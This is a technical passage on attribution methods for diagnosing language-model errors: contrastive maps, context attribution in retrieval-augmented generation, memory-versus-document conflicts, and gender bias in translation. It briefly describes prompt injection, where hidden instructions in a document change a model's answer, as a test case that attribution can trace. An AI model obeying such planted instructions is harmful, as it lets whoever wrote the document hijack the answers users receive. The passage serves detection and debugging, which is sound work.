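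Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, found a mistake in one of these comparisons. For a set of natural sentences, Ferrando and colleagues had treated the first subject in the sentence as the evidence, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. These wrong labels caused many of the apparent errors, and when Arras and colleagues corrected them, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 Small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

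Their new benchmark has about 29,000 examples and includes newer models. The table gives the same ranking measure for contrastive scores.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
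| Random | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama, and the researchers don't know why. Neither gradient method did much better than chance on Llama, so a shortlist based on gradients could easily leave out the word that matters. The benchmark covers only sentences in which the model chose the right verb, so the ranking of methods might be different when it chooses the wrong one.

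Ferrando and colleagues recommend using ALTI-Logit alongside other methods for debugging. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024), which examines how language models translate ambiguous pronouns, therefore pairs ALTI-Logit with occlusion.

### Failures in newer models

Tan and colleagues applied contrastive AttnLRP to errors by small Qwen3 models. In one case, a user asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary for Japan without commas. The 0.6-billion-parameter model began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma.

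With "and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction should have had a negative score, because it was a reason not to write a comma. Its score was negative in the version with 4 billion parameters but not in the small model. Comparing the two maps helps because the failing model's map alone doesn't highlight a missing influence.

The attribution map alone pointed to a cause in 34 of 57 failures from tests of instruction following, mathematics and coding. The most common pattern was too little weight on relevant tokens. Mathematics failures were the hardest to explain. After "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4", the small model ranked "0" above the correct digit, "1". The mistake probably came from the calculation inside the network, which no map of the input could explain.

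Deciding whether a map explains an error also takes judgement. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on how to classify 71% of the instruction-following cases, 50% of the mathematics cases and 47% of the coding cases. Agreement on coding rose to 88% after the discussion.

Masking tokens gave evidence that was less subjective. In 60 failures, the researchers masked the highest-scoring tokens until the wrong word was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. But the test counts any change as a success, even if the new word is also wrong, and the researchers didn't compare these results with masking tokens in random order. An engineer who repeats the test should check that the foil replaces the wrong word.

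### "Zijn" instead of "haar"

In the earlier Dutch example, M2M-100 translated "The teacher loses her job" as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", using "zijn" (his) instead of "haar" (her). The model gave "zijn" a probability of 0.65, so it was the most likely word at that position. In the attribution map that Sarti and colleagues published, "her" had the highest score for this word, 0.21, but the scores have no sign, so they can't show whether "her" made "zijn" more or less likely.

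The score may be high because "her" calls for a possessive pronoun, which could be either "zijn" or "haar". Using "haar" as a foil would remove this shared influence, but if the software then took a norm, the result would still have no sign. Two of the contrastive methods in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) take a norm in this way. Gradient times input or occlusion would keep the sign.

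Sarti and colleagues tested the noun's effect by replacing "leraar" (male teacher) with the gender-neutral "leerkracht". They compared the scores for "haar" in the two versions.

| Measure for "haar" | Change when "leerkracht" replaced "leraar" |
|---|---|
| Probability | +0.20 |
| Score of the Dutch noun | +0.18 |
| Score of "her" | −0.10 |
| Score of "teacher" | −0.01 |

The rise in probability is the best evidence in this case, because it shows that the choice of noun affected the choice of pronoun. The noun probably doesn't account for the whole error. With "zijn" at 0.65, "haar" could have had at most 0.35 before the swap, and so at most 0.55 after it.

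The attribution scores are much harder to interpret. The score of "her" fell even though the correct pronoun became more likely, so someone looking only at the map might conclude that the swap made the translation worse.

To test whether the model had used "her", the engineer could also change it to "his" in the English sentence, keep "leraar" in the Dutch, and again measure the logit of "zijn" minus the logit of "haar". If the difference hardly changed, the model had made little use of the English pronoun's gender. If it rose sharply, "her" had favoured "haar", but other evidence had outweighed it.

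The engineer should also ask why the model wrote "leraar", since it chose that word first. The model gave "leraar" a probability of only 0.28, and in the attribution for that choice, "her" scored 0.09 and "teacher" scored 0.20. The same procedure works with "lerares", a female teacher, as the foil.

### "The key to the cabinets are"

Language models tend to have trouble with subject-verb agreement in the same complex sentences that people find difficult. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that the models may rely on narrow patterns or surface cues rather than a general rule. When a model writes "The key to the cabinets are", the obvious hypothesis is that it matched the verb to "cabinets".

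The output is "are" and the foil is "is". Changing "cabinets" to "cabinet" is a better test than deleting it, because deletion leaves "The key to the", after which neither verb fits. The engineer can also change "key" to "keys" and run all four combinations. The numbers below are invented.

| Text before the verb | Logit of "are" minus logit of "is" |
|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets | 0.8 |
| The key to the cabinet | −2.4 |
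| The keys to the cabinets | 3.5 |
| The keys to the cabinet | 1.9 |

Changing "cabinets" to "cabinet" lowers the difference by 3.2 and corrects the verb, which supports the hypothesis. Changing "key" to "keys" raises the difference by 2.7, so the subject also affects the prediction, but the plural "cabinets" outweighs it. In the last row, the model favors "are" after the singular "cabinet", so it doesn't simply copy the number of the nearest noun. An engineer who ran only the first edit might have concluded that it did.

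Ferrando and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 XL. For several grammatical rules, the tokens that should have determined the answer tended to contribute less when the model got it wrong. A low score for "key" would therefore be a warning sign, although the model can still choose the wrong word when the score is high.

One sentence isn't enough to establish a general fault. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) uses 50 prompts for each pair of verb forms and makes the change in both directions, for example from first person to third and from third to first. It then copies the output of individual attention heads from one run into the other and measures how much of the original logit difference returns. This can show where in the network the agreement happens, which is useful to someone who plans to change the model itself but unnecessary for an engineer who can only change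 the prompt.

### Signs of a false diagnosis

If a foil differs from the output in several ways, the map mixes the reasons for each difference. If the foil for "zijn" were "een" (a), the scores would partly reflect why the model wrote a possessive pronoun at all. A very unlikely foil causes a similar problem because the map may mostly show why that word doesn't fit.

Foils can also fail because of how the tokenizer splits words. "Leraar" and "lerares" start with the same letters and may share their first token. If they do, the logit difference at that position is zero and there is nothing to attribute. The comparison has to start at the first token that differs.

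An edit that changes more than one thing can alter the prediction for a reason other than the one being tested. Replacing "her job" with "Maria's job" changes the clue to gender, but it also removes the pronoun and introduces a second person who may not be the teacher. Even the careful replacement of "leraar" with "leerkracht" affected other probabilities. The new noun was 0.23 less probable than the old one, and the probability of the next word, "verliest", rose by 0.13. To check that gender explains the result, the engineer could try a masculine noun as unlikely as "leerkracht". If that also made "haar" more probable, the gender explanation would be in doubt.

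When the two candidates are almost tied, nearly any edit can change which one ranks first. With a logit difference of 0.1, replacing a comma might be enough. The size of the change in the logit difference is better evidence than a change in the top word, and it should be clearly larger than the change from the control edit in step 7.

The reverse can happen when the logit difference is large. An edit might reduce it from 3.0 to 0.2 without changing the output, and an engineer who looked only at the output would wrongly reject a good hypothesis. The test should therefore measure the logit difference itself. Nguyen's Attribution Contract gives the general rule that a test should re-score whatever quantity the attribution explained.

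Finally, an engineer who looks at almost any attribution map long enough will find a plausible explanation for the prediction. Step 5 only protects against this if the engineer writes down the expected result before running the edit and keeps a record of the expectations that fail. If three hypotheses fail and a fourth succeeds, the fourth needs testing on new sentences before anyone changes the prompt or the training data because of it.

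## Checking whether the model used the context it was given

Many systems give a model documents along with a question, so that it can base its answer on them. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. An engineer who checks the answer has three questions to keep apart:

- Did the context change the output?
- Which part of the context changed it?
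- Was that the right part?

Comparing runs with and without the documents shows whether they changed the output, and attribution scores can show which passage did. Someone then has to read that passage and judge whether it supports the answer.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. Suppose a report says that profits fell in spring and rose in summer, and the model writes that they fell in summer. No sentence in the report supports this, but the statement about spring may have caused it. A passage may also fully support an answer that the model would have given without it.

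### Citations the model writes itself

Many RAG systems tell the model to cite the retrieved passages. A citation that looks correct is weak evidence that the model used the passage, because the model may arrive at an answer first and then cite whatever looks similar. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation. The researchers copied statements from Command R+'s answers into random documents, and the model cited those documents in 116 of 936 cases (12%).

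Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. They copied four words from a sentence in its answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited for that sentence, then ran the model again. In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and first cited an article about Heath Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

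The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of sentences on the Natural Questions dataset, 14.8% on HAGRID, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 2.9% on RAGTruth. These rates show how easily a few matching words can attract a citation, but they don't directly estimate how many citations are wrong in ordinary use, where nobody plants text. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better, in a comparison that could have detected a difference of about 7 percentage points.

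In another version of the test, the result would look alarming without a control run. Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and the model cited those passages in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words, the figure was 100%, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer cited.

### Tracing changed words back to the context

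PECoRe detects the effect of context from the model's predictions instead of its citations. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues developed it for translation, where the choice of pronoun often depends on an earlier sentence (*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, 2023). In their example, a model translated an English question as "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?", with the feminine "they", when it had the earlier sentences, and as "Ils sont à l'hôtel?", with the masculine, when it didn't.

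PECoRe first finds the words that depended on the context. The two translations have different word orders, so comparing them position by position wouldn't work. Instead, the program feeds the first translation back to the model one token at a time, once with the context and once without, and compares the two sets of probabilities for each next token. The measure that worked best overall was the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

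KL = Σ_w p(w) × log [ p(w) / q(w) ]

where p(w) is the probability of token w with the context, q(w) is its probability without it, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the context raises "elles" from 0.2 to 0.9 and lowers "ils" from 0.8 to 0.1. The divergence is then about 1.15. For a word whose probability only moves from 0.94 to 0.95, it is about 0.001. In most of the tests, PECoRe counted a token as context-sensitive if its divergence was at least one standard deviation above the average for the sentence.

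PECoRe then looks for the cause of each context-sensitive token. It keeps the translation so far, "Sont-", and uses the word the model would write next without the context, "ils", as the foil. A contrastive gradient method scores each context token by how much it contributed to the model choosing "elles" over "ils", and PECoRe keeps the highest-scoring tokens. The engineer doesn't have to know in advance which word to explain or what to compare it with.

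Sarti and colleagues tested PECoRe on 650 English sentences with French translations in which people had marked the ambiguous words and the clues that resolved them. They first counted how often the context had mattered, and a correct translation turned out to be poor evidence that a model had used it. On film dialogue, their largest OpusMT model chose the right pronoun in 83% of cases. It needed the context in 58% of cases and was right without needing it in the other 25%, often because it used the masculine by default. On handwritten examples of ambiguous pronouns, it was right in 68% of cases and needed the context in 31%. On examples of ambiguous nouns and verbs, it was right in 38% and needed the context in 10%.

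The divergence agreed with the human markings at least as well as measures based only on the chosen word's probability. The share of gradient that fell on the context matched them poorly, so heavy shading over a document doesn't establish that the document changed a particular word. Agreement about the clues dropped when PECoRe had to find the context-sensitive words itself instead of starting from the words people had marked. But some of its apparent mistakes were real effects of context that the annotators hadn't been looking for. All these comparisons measure plausibility, or agreement with human judgment, and a model can rely on clues that people would ignore.

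PECoRe is perhaps most useful for finding errors that nobody would think to test for. One model translated the rugby score "26-00" as "26:00", and PECoRe traced the colon to the time "10:00" in the previous sentence. Another model used the feminine "elles" for a king and a princess, where French requires the masculine. PECoRe traced that choice to "a mob of market women", so the model had relied on the wrong part of the context.

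### Turning the scores into citations

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adapts PECoRe to answers based on several documents. Its method, MIRAGE, finds the context-sensitive tokens in an answer and scores the document tokens for each one. It keeps the top three document tokens, or the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them.

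On 1,144 short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human judgements in 83.4% of cases, or 86.7% after the researchers tuned its threshold on 142 annotated examples. A separate 11-billion-parameter model that judged whether each document entailed the answer reached 84.2% with machine translation and 68.0% without it. The annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, not whether the model used it.

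For longer answers, the researchers compared MIRAGE with the models' own citations and used the entailment model to score both. For Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, MIRAGE raised recall from 24.3% to 46.5% and precision from 41.4% to 44.7%. For Llama 2, it raised recall from 19.8% to 29.1%, but precision fell from 37.9% to 26.2%.

In one example, the model wrote that entering a code on a keypad could *prevent* false alarms, but the retrieved document described only using the code to stop a siren that had already gone off. The model cited this document and the entailment model accepted the citation, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count MIRAGE's result as a success. But if the model wrote the sentence because it misread the document, a method that looks for causes should have identified the document. Deleting the document and checking whether the sentence became less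 likely would show whether the model had relied on it.

MIRAGE needs the model's weights, plus two forward passes and one backward pass for each context-sensitive token. Its default threshold depends on the average divergence for the answer, so it usually flags some tokens even when the documents had little effect. An engineer should therefore check how large the divergence is before reading the citations.

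### ContextCite

ContextCite scores whole sentences or passages by removing them at random. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Keep or remove each sentence with equal probability, and record the probability of the original answer given what is left.
3. Repeat this, typically 32 times or more.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the answer's probability from the sentences present.

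The formula is

log [ p / (1 − p) ] ≈ b + Σ_i w_i v_i

where p is the probability of the original answer, v_i is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not, and b is a constant. The weight w_i is the attribution score of sentence i. The left side can take any value, unlike a probability, which makes it easier to fit with a straight line. ContextCite resembles LIME, except that it gives every altered prompt equal weight.

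With 98 sentences and 32 runs, ordinary regression couldn't determine the weights. ContextCite uses LASSO, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute sizes and so sets most of them to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of influential sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

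ContextCite explains one statement in a longer answer by holding the answer's earlier text fixed and scoring only the context. This avoids what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, but it misses any influence the context has on the statement through that earlier text. The same runs can be used to explain every statement in the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores with two measures. The top-k log-probability drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability when the k highest-scoring sentences are removed together:

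drop = log p(answer | full context) − log p(answer | context without the top k)

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well the attribution scores predict the effect of removing other sets of sentences. The analyst removes sentences at random, many times, and each time adds up the scores of those that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the probabilities the model gives the answer when it sees only the remaining sentences. In the invented example below, four sentences have scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0.

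| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | −0.9 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | −3.8 |
| 3 | 0 | −4.6 |

Both columns give the same order, so the LDS is 1. If the last two log-probabilities changed places, it would be 0.8.

With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradient norms, text similarity and single-sentence removal on three datasets and two models. Averaged attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) later tested ContextCite on Llama 3 8B in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They found an LDS of 0.97 on questions about Wikipedia articles, 0.94 on news summaries and 0.87 on questions that require several documents. ContextCite had the highest LDS on every model and dataset in their main comparison. But in all six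 comparisons on Qwen3 models, removing the top sentence chosen by AttriBoT, which estimates the effect of removing one sentence at a time, produced a larger drop than removing the one chosen by ContextCite. Each method tended to do best on the measure closest to its own calculation, so an engineer should choose the measure that fits the question before comparing methods.

Prompt injections provide a test with a known cause, much like planted shortcuts. In these attacks, someone hides an instruction in a document to change the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the hidden text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. However, hidden instructions are easy to find because they change the answer so much.

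Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe several ways the method can fail. If two passages contain the same fact, the answer changes only when both are missing, and a sum of separate weights can't represent this. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the method may not attribute the age to any part of the context, because the model can work it out from the birth year it has just written. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, for example if "he" now refers to someone else. They suggest setting aside a few removals when fitting the formula, then checking whether the formula predicts their effects.

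### Methods that need fewer runs

ContextCite's 32 runs are practical for occasional debugging, but they take too much computation to repeat for every answer in a busy service. AT2, from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, does most of its computation in a training stage. It learns how much each attention head should count, rather than averaging attention weights. In training, it removes random parts of the context in 2,000 examples, 32 times each, and finds the combination of heads that best predicts the effects of these removals.

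Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, but scoring a new answer takes less than half as long as one forward pass. After about 2,000 answers, AT2 has used less total compute than a method that runs the model 32 times per answer. AT2 was about as accurate as ContextCite's approach with many removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Training on general examples worked about as well as training on the task itself.

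AT2 can find the passages behind an answer, but it can't show why the model wrote "1987" instead of "1994", because it relies on attention weights, which are the same whichever foil the analyst chooses.

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by choosing removals less randomly. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler with many slot machines must divide plays between trying new machines and using those that have paid well. The paper's method, CAMAB, estimates each sentence's weight and tracks how uncertain the estimate is. In each round it draws a plausible weight for every sentence, keeps the sentences with positive draws, runs the model and updates the estimates. It therefore uses more of the runs to test promising and uncertain sentences.

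With 40 runs on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several documents, removing the sentence CAMAB ranked highest lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.521, compared with 0.475 for SHAP and 0.429 for ContextCite. On news summaries, CAMAB and SHAP scored almost the same. For 200 HotpotQA questions, people had marked which sentences were evidence. CAMAB's top sentence was one of these in 78% of cases, SHAP's in 68%, and a randomly chosen sentence in 5.5%.

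CAMAB's advantage over SHAP shrinks as the number of runs grows. Pan and colleagues attribute ContextCite's weaker results to its need for more samples. But on HotpotQA, increasing ContextCite's runs from 20 to 60 barely improved its results, so some other difference in the set-up probably contributed.

| Method | Cost per answer | One-off cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 2 forward passes, plus 1 backward pass per context-sensitive token | None with the default threshold | Weights |
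| ContextCite | 32 or more forward passes | None | Probability of the original answer |
| CAMAB | 20 to 60 forward passes | None | Log-probabilities of the original answer's tokens |
| AT2 | Less than half of one forward pass | About 64,000 forward passes | Attention weights |

ContextCite or CAMAB is the simplest choice for a handful of suspicious answers. AT2 makes sense when you need to explain thousands of answers from an open model.

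### When the model already has the answer

All these methods become less reliable when the document repeats something the model learned in training. Suppose the correct answer has a log-probability of −0.2 (82%) with the document and −0.3 (74%) without it. The document contains the answer and the citation matches it, but the document hardly changed the prediction. If one sentence accounts for 0.09 of the 0.1 difference in log-probability, software that rescales the scores to sum to 100% will give that sentence 90%, and the map will look like strong evidence of reliance.

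If the answer's log-probability without the document were −6, a probability of about 0.25%, the same citation would mean something different. The engineer should therefore record the answer's log-probability without any documents before looking at passage scores. A low passage score can mean that the passage is irrelevant, that another passage repeats it, or that the model can already produce the fact from its parameters.

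Trinh and colleagues studied this problem by controlling what the models had learned. They built a dataset of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with a context of six passages, three from a collection they used for fine-tuning and three from a collection they left out. They applied four attribution methods to Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, before and after fine-tuning, and introduced four measures.

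The base-model context attribution score, or BCS, tests the top passages on the model before fine-tuning. It combines two ratios:

U = (A_top − A_none) / (A_all − A_none)

R = (A_all − A_rest) / (A_all − A_none)

BCS = √(U × R)

Here A is the model's accuracy when it is given only the top passages, no context, all the passages, or all but the top ones. U shows whether the top passages are enough for a correct answer, and R shows whether they are necessary. With Qwen3 32B, ContextCite's top passage alone recovered 57% of the accuracy that the full context added, but removing it lost only 7%, for a BCS of 0.20. The other passages evidently contained much of the same information.

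Cross-model context attribution consistency compares the ranking of passages before and after fine-tuning, giving most weight to the top ranks. It ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.3 on average, so the lowest results were only slightly above chance. The attribution preservation score, the harmonic mean of this consistency and the BCS, never exceeded 0.48.

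Source separation precision is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as inside or outside the fine-tuning data. The methods weren't designed to produce labels, so the researchers added rules to convert their scores into labels. The best result was 0.52, and guessing would give 0.50. The conversion rules probably don't explain the low score, because no threshold separated the two kinds of passage on the two smaller models.

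The log-probability drop and the LDS do not detect this problem because both also work by removing text. If the model can answer without a passage, removing the passage has little effect. A method that scores the passage near zero predicts that effect correctly, so it does well on both measures.

Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage containing useful knowledge should keep its score even if the model has learned the same facts. Whether it should depends on what the score is meant to measure. A fine-tuned model may depend less on the passage, in which case a lower score accurately describes its behaviour. The experiment does show that a low score can't distinguish useless evidence from evidence the model no longer needs. A program that deletes low-scoring passages could therefore remove the source a reader needs to verify the answer. Fine-tuning is also only a stand-in for the much longer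 training that gives a model most of its knowledge.

### Looking for memory inside the model

When a document agrees with what a model has memorized, the output doesn't show which one the model used. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a difference in the model's internal states. They used 250 short Wikipedia passages, half from before March 2017, which the models had probably trained on, and half from after February 2018, which the researchers treated as unseen.

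They ran each model with and without a passage and recorded the internal state at the last token in selected layers. For each layer they calculated

s = (h_c − h_0) · v

where h_c is the internal state with the passage, h_0 is the state without it, and v is the direction in which these differences vary most. The dot reduces the whole change to a single number. A simple classifier then used these numbers, along with measures of how far the outputs differed, to predict whether the passage came from the training data.

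Yu and colleagues report the results as AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a random seen passage than to a random unseen one. Across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Methods based on the likelihood of the passage's text reached only 0.55 to 0.60. Nearly all the useful information came from the internal states, and leaving out the output measures changed the average AUC by only 0.003.

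The result held up under several checks. When the researchers matched the passages by topic, the AUC changed by at most 0.06 on the three models they tested. Shuffling the labels reduced it to about 0.50, the value expected by chance. On a dataset of books, it ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. The most informative layers differed between models. Adding noise to groups of those layers lowered the AUC, though adding it to the earliest layers often lowered the AUC more.

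On another dataset, MIMIR, the AUC was only 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to differences in where MIMIR's seen and unseen texts came from. Another possible explanation is that the Wikipedia result depends partly on dates, since all the unseen passages were newer and matching topics wouldn't remove every sign of a passage's age. A version of the method that used the labels to choose v reached 0.97 to 0.98 on three models, but those figures may be too high because the evaluation included the passages used to choose v.

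The researchers caution that the method detects differences between groups of passages and can't determine whether a particular answer came from the document or from memory. A model may rely on a document even if it saw the same text in training, and an unseen document may contain familiar facts. Finding no difference therefore doesn't prove that a model uses its documents reliably, and finding one doesn't prove that exposure in training caused it. An engineer who doubts a single answer will learn more by editing the document.

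### Altering the fact in the document

Suppose an annual report states that a company was founded in 1987, and the model's summary includes that year. The engineer changes 1987 to 1994 throughout the report, starts a new conversation and asks for the summary again. If the model writes 1994, it can take the year from the document. If it still writes 1987, it is relying on memory or on a clue in the report that the engineer overlooked.

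Comparing log-probabilities gives more information than the written answer alone. In this invented example, the score is the log-probability of "1987" minus that of "1994", with the same text before the year in both cases. Each log-probability covers the whole year because the two years may share their first token.

| Document | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Original report, with 1987 | 6 | 6 |
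| Altered report, with 1994 | −5 | 3 |

Altering the year in the report distinguishes the two models, whereas removing the report has the same effect on both. After the alteration, Model A gives the new year despite having memorized the old one, while Model B still gives the old year. Even for Model A, this doesn't establish that the original "1987" came from the report. It shows what the model does when the report and its memory conflict, but when they agree, the model could use either or both.

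Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, used 450 questions, mainly about facts such as who directed a film, to measure how often models follow an altered fact. When a single sentence contradicted the model's usual answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5 when the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, which is why the test needs a new conversation.

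Well-known facts were harder to override. In conversations where Llama 4 Maverick had already answered, it followed the new sentence for 84.6% of obscure facts but only 53.8% of well-known ones. The prompt's wording mattered even more. Models nearly always followed the document when told to use only the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. A test should therefore use the same instructions as the real system, and include well-known facts if the real documents do.

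The rest of the passage also has to be consistent with the edit. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier studies. In one, researchers replaced names in existing passages, and models kept their original answers about 47% of the time. In the other, the contradicting passages were fluently written from scratch, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to details that still fit the old answer after a name is replaced. If an engineer changes the founding year in an annual report that mentions a 30th anniversary in 2017, the anniversary has to change too. As a control, the engineer can alter an unrelated fact, such as the head office's address, and check that the model still gives the same founding year.

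### Matching results to faults

Once the engineer knows whether the context mattered and which passage had the most effect, they can read that passage and choose a repair. Shortening the context can help when irrelevant text distracts the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues improved answers on two datasets by keeping only the highest-scoring sentences and running the model again. They point out that this can't help if the model relied on the wrong sentences, because those are the ones that remain. The repairs below are starting points, and each needs to be tested by rerunning the model on new examples.

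| Pattern of results | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the document hardly matters, but the model follows an altered fact | Perhaps none: memory and the document agree | Keep the citation for readers, but don't treat it as proof of use |
| Removing the document hardly matters, and the model ignores an altered fact | Memory overrides the document | Tell the model to use only the document, then repeat the test with well-known facts |
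| An irrelevant passage has the highest score | The model used the wrong evidence | Remove that passage and improve the search |
| The right passage has the highest score, but the answer misstates it | The model misread the passage | Check for ambiguous or garbled text and shorten the context |
| Every passage scores near zero, but removing all of them changes the answer | Several passages contain the same fact | Remove the matching passages as a group and score them together |
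| A statement has no source in the context, but an earlier statement in the answer does | The influence is indirect | Attribute the earlier statement first |
| The cited passage scores near zero and another scores highly | The model added the citation afterwards | Check whether the high-scoring passage supports the answer, and cite it if so |
| A sentence containing instructions has the highest score | Prompt injection | Remove the sentence and investigate where the document came from |

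## Finding what drives gendered and stereotyped wording

The English word "teacher" doesn't specify gender. Italian, Spanish, French and German usually need a masculine or feminine noun with a matching article, so a model translating into them has to pick one, and an auditor can see which from a single word such as "il" or "la". English output is harder to audit because a model can write "the teacher" throughout, which doesn't show whether it associates the teacher with a gender.

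A masculine word in the translation can come from a failure to use the gender given in the source, or from a bias in which gender the model uses when the source gives none. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", "she" is the developer, so making the developer masculine is an error. "The developer argued with the designer" doesn't give the developer's gender, so neither a masculine nor a feminine translation would be wrong, and a bias only shows up across many such sentences.

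When the source states a gender, the analyst knows which token should matter and uses attribution to check whether it did. When the source leaves the gender open, the analyst uses attribution to look for what the model used instead. This may be another word in the sentence, or the model may not have relied on any word in it.

### Guessing a gender the source leaves open

Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and "it". Sarti and colleagues gave a Turkish-to-English model 49 sentences of the form "O bir …" ("he or she is a …"), each with a different occupation. The model used "she" in five translations and never used a gender-neutral form.

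They then tested whether attribution scores reflected the stereotypes, using US labour statistics on the percentage of women in each occupation. The measure was Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of occupations and checks whether two lists rank them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

With 49 occupations there are 1,176 pairs. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.25 means that about 62% of them are in the same order.

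Sarti and colleagues first used the model's own translations to test whether scores were higher for occupations with a lopsided workforce, whichever gender dominated. They then replaced "she" with "he" in the English and compared the change in each score with the percentage of women in each occupation. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Measure | Own translation: "o" | Own translation: occupation | "She" to "he": "o" | "She" to "he": occupation |
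|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.16 | 0.25* | 0.23* | 0.00 |
| Gradient times input | −0.11 | 0.22* | 0.22* | −0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The probability of the English pronoun, which needs no attribution method, had a τ of only 0.01 in the first comparison but −0.44 in the second, a much stronger correlation than any attribution score had. In about 72% of pairs of occupations, the model preferred "he" to "she" less for the occupation with more women.

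This is weaker evidence against attribution than it seems, because there is almost nothing in the sentences for it to find. "O" has no gender and "bir" means "a", so any difference between two sentences has to come from the occupation. The scores were also norms, so they had no sign. It's still odd that after the swap the scores for "o" followed the statistics while those for the occupation mostly didn't. I know of no good explanation in the results.

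 Sarti and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of their software and not as a definitive analysis of bias.

Attribution is more useful when a sentence contains many words that might suggest a gender. In *What Triggers my Model?*, Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025) collected 60 natural English sentences that mention a person without revealing the person's gender, such as "For someone who is normally a business writer, that is very valuable." OPUS-MT, a small translation model, made the person masculine in 88.3% of the German translations. For a third of the English sentences, most readers judged the person to be a woman.

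The researchers wrote an opposite-gender version of each German translation by hand. They then computed contrastive scores for the English words at the first point where the two versions differed, for example where one had "der" and the other "die". Twenty annotators had already marked any words in each sentence that affected their impression of the person's gender. The researchers took the few top words that made up 20% of a sentence's total score. At least one annotator had marked 83.3% of these words, and at least two had marked 68.3%.

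The paper gives no chance level for either figure, and chance alone could produce high ones. Sentences averaged about 20 words, and a word counted as a match if any one of 20 people marked it. Suppose 14 words remain after removing articles and punctuation, and the annotators together marked ten of them. A word drawn at random would then match 71% of the time. The 83.3% is also the best result from more than a dozen settings, although most of the others came close. Drawing the same number of random words from the same sentences would give the missing baseline. Without it, the overlap can't show that the model and the annotators respond to the same cues. Even an overlap above chance would be evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

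The researchers wanted to study the context, so the ranking also leaves out the word for the person, which may well be the main source of a stereotype. If a model writes "der" by default and "die" only when something prompts it, a masculine translation may have no trigger, yet some word will still rank first. In a sentence about a whisky company's consumers, the top words were "scotch" and "maker". This fits a stereotype about who drinks whisky, so it would be easy to accept it as the explanation without checking further.

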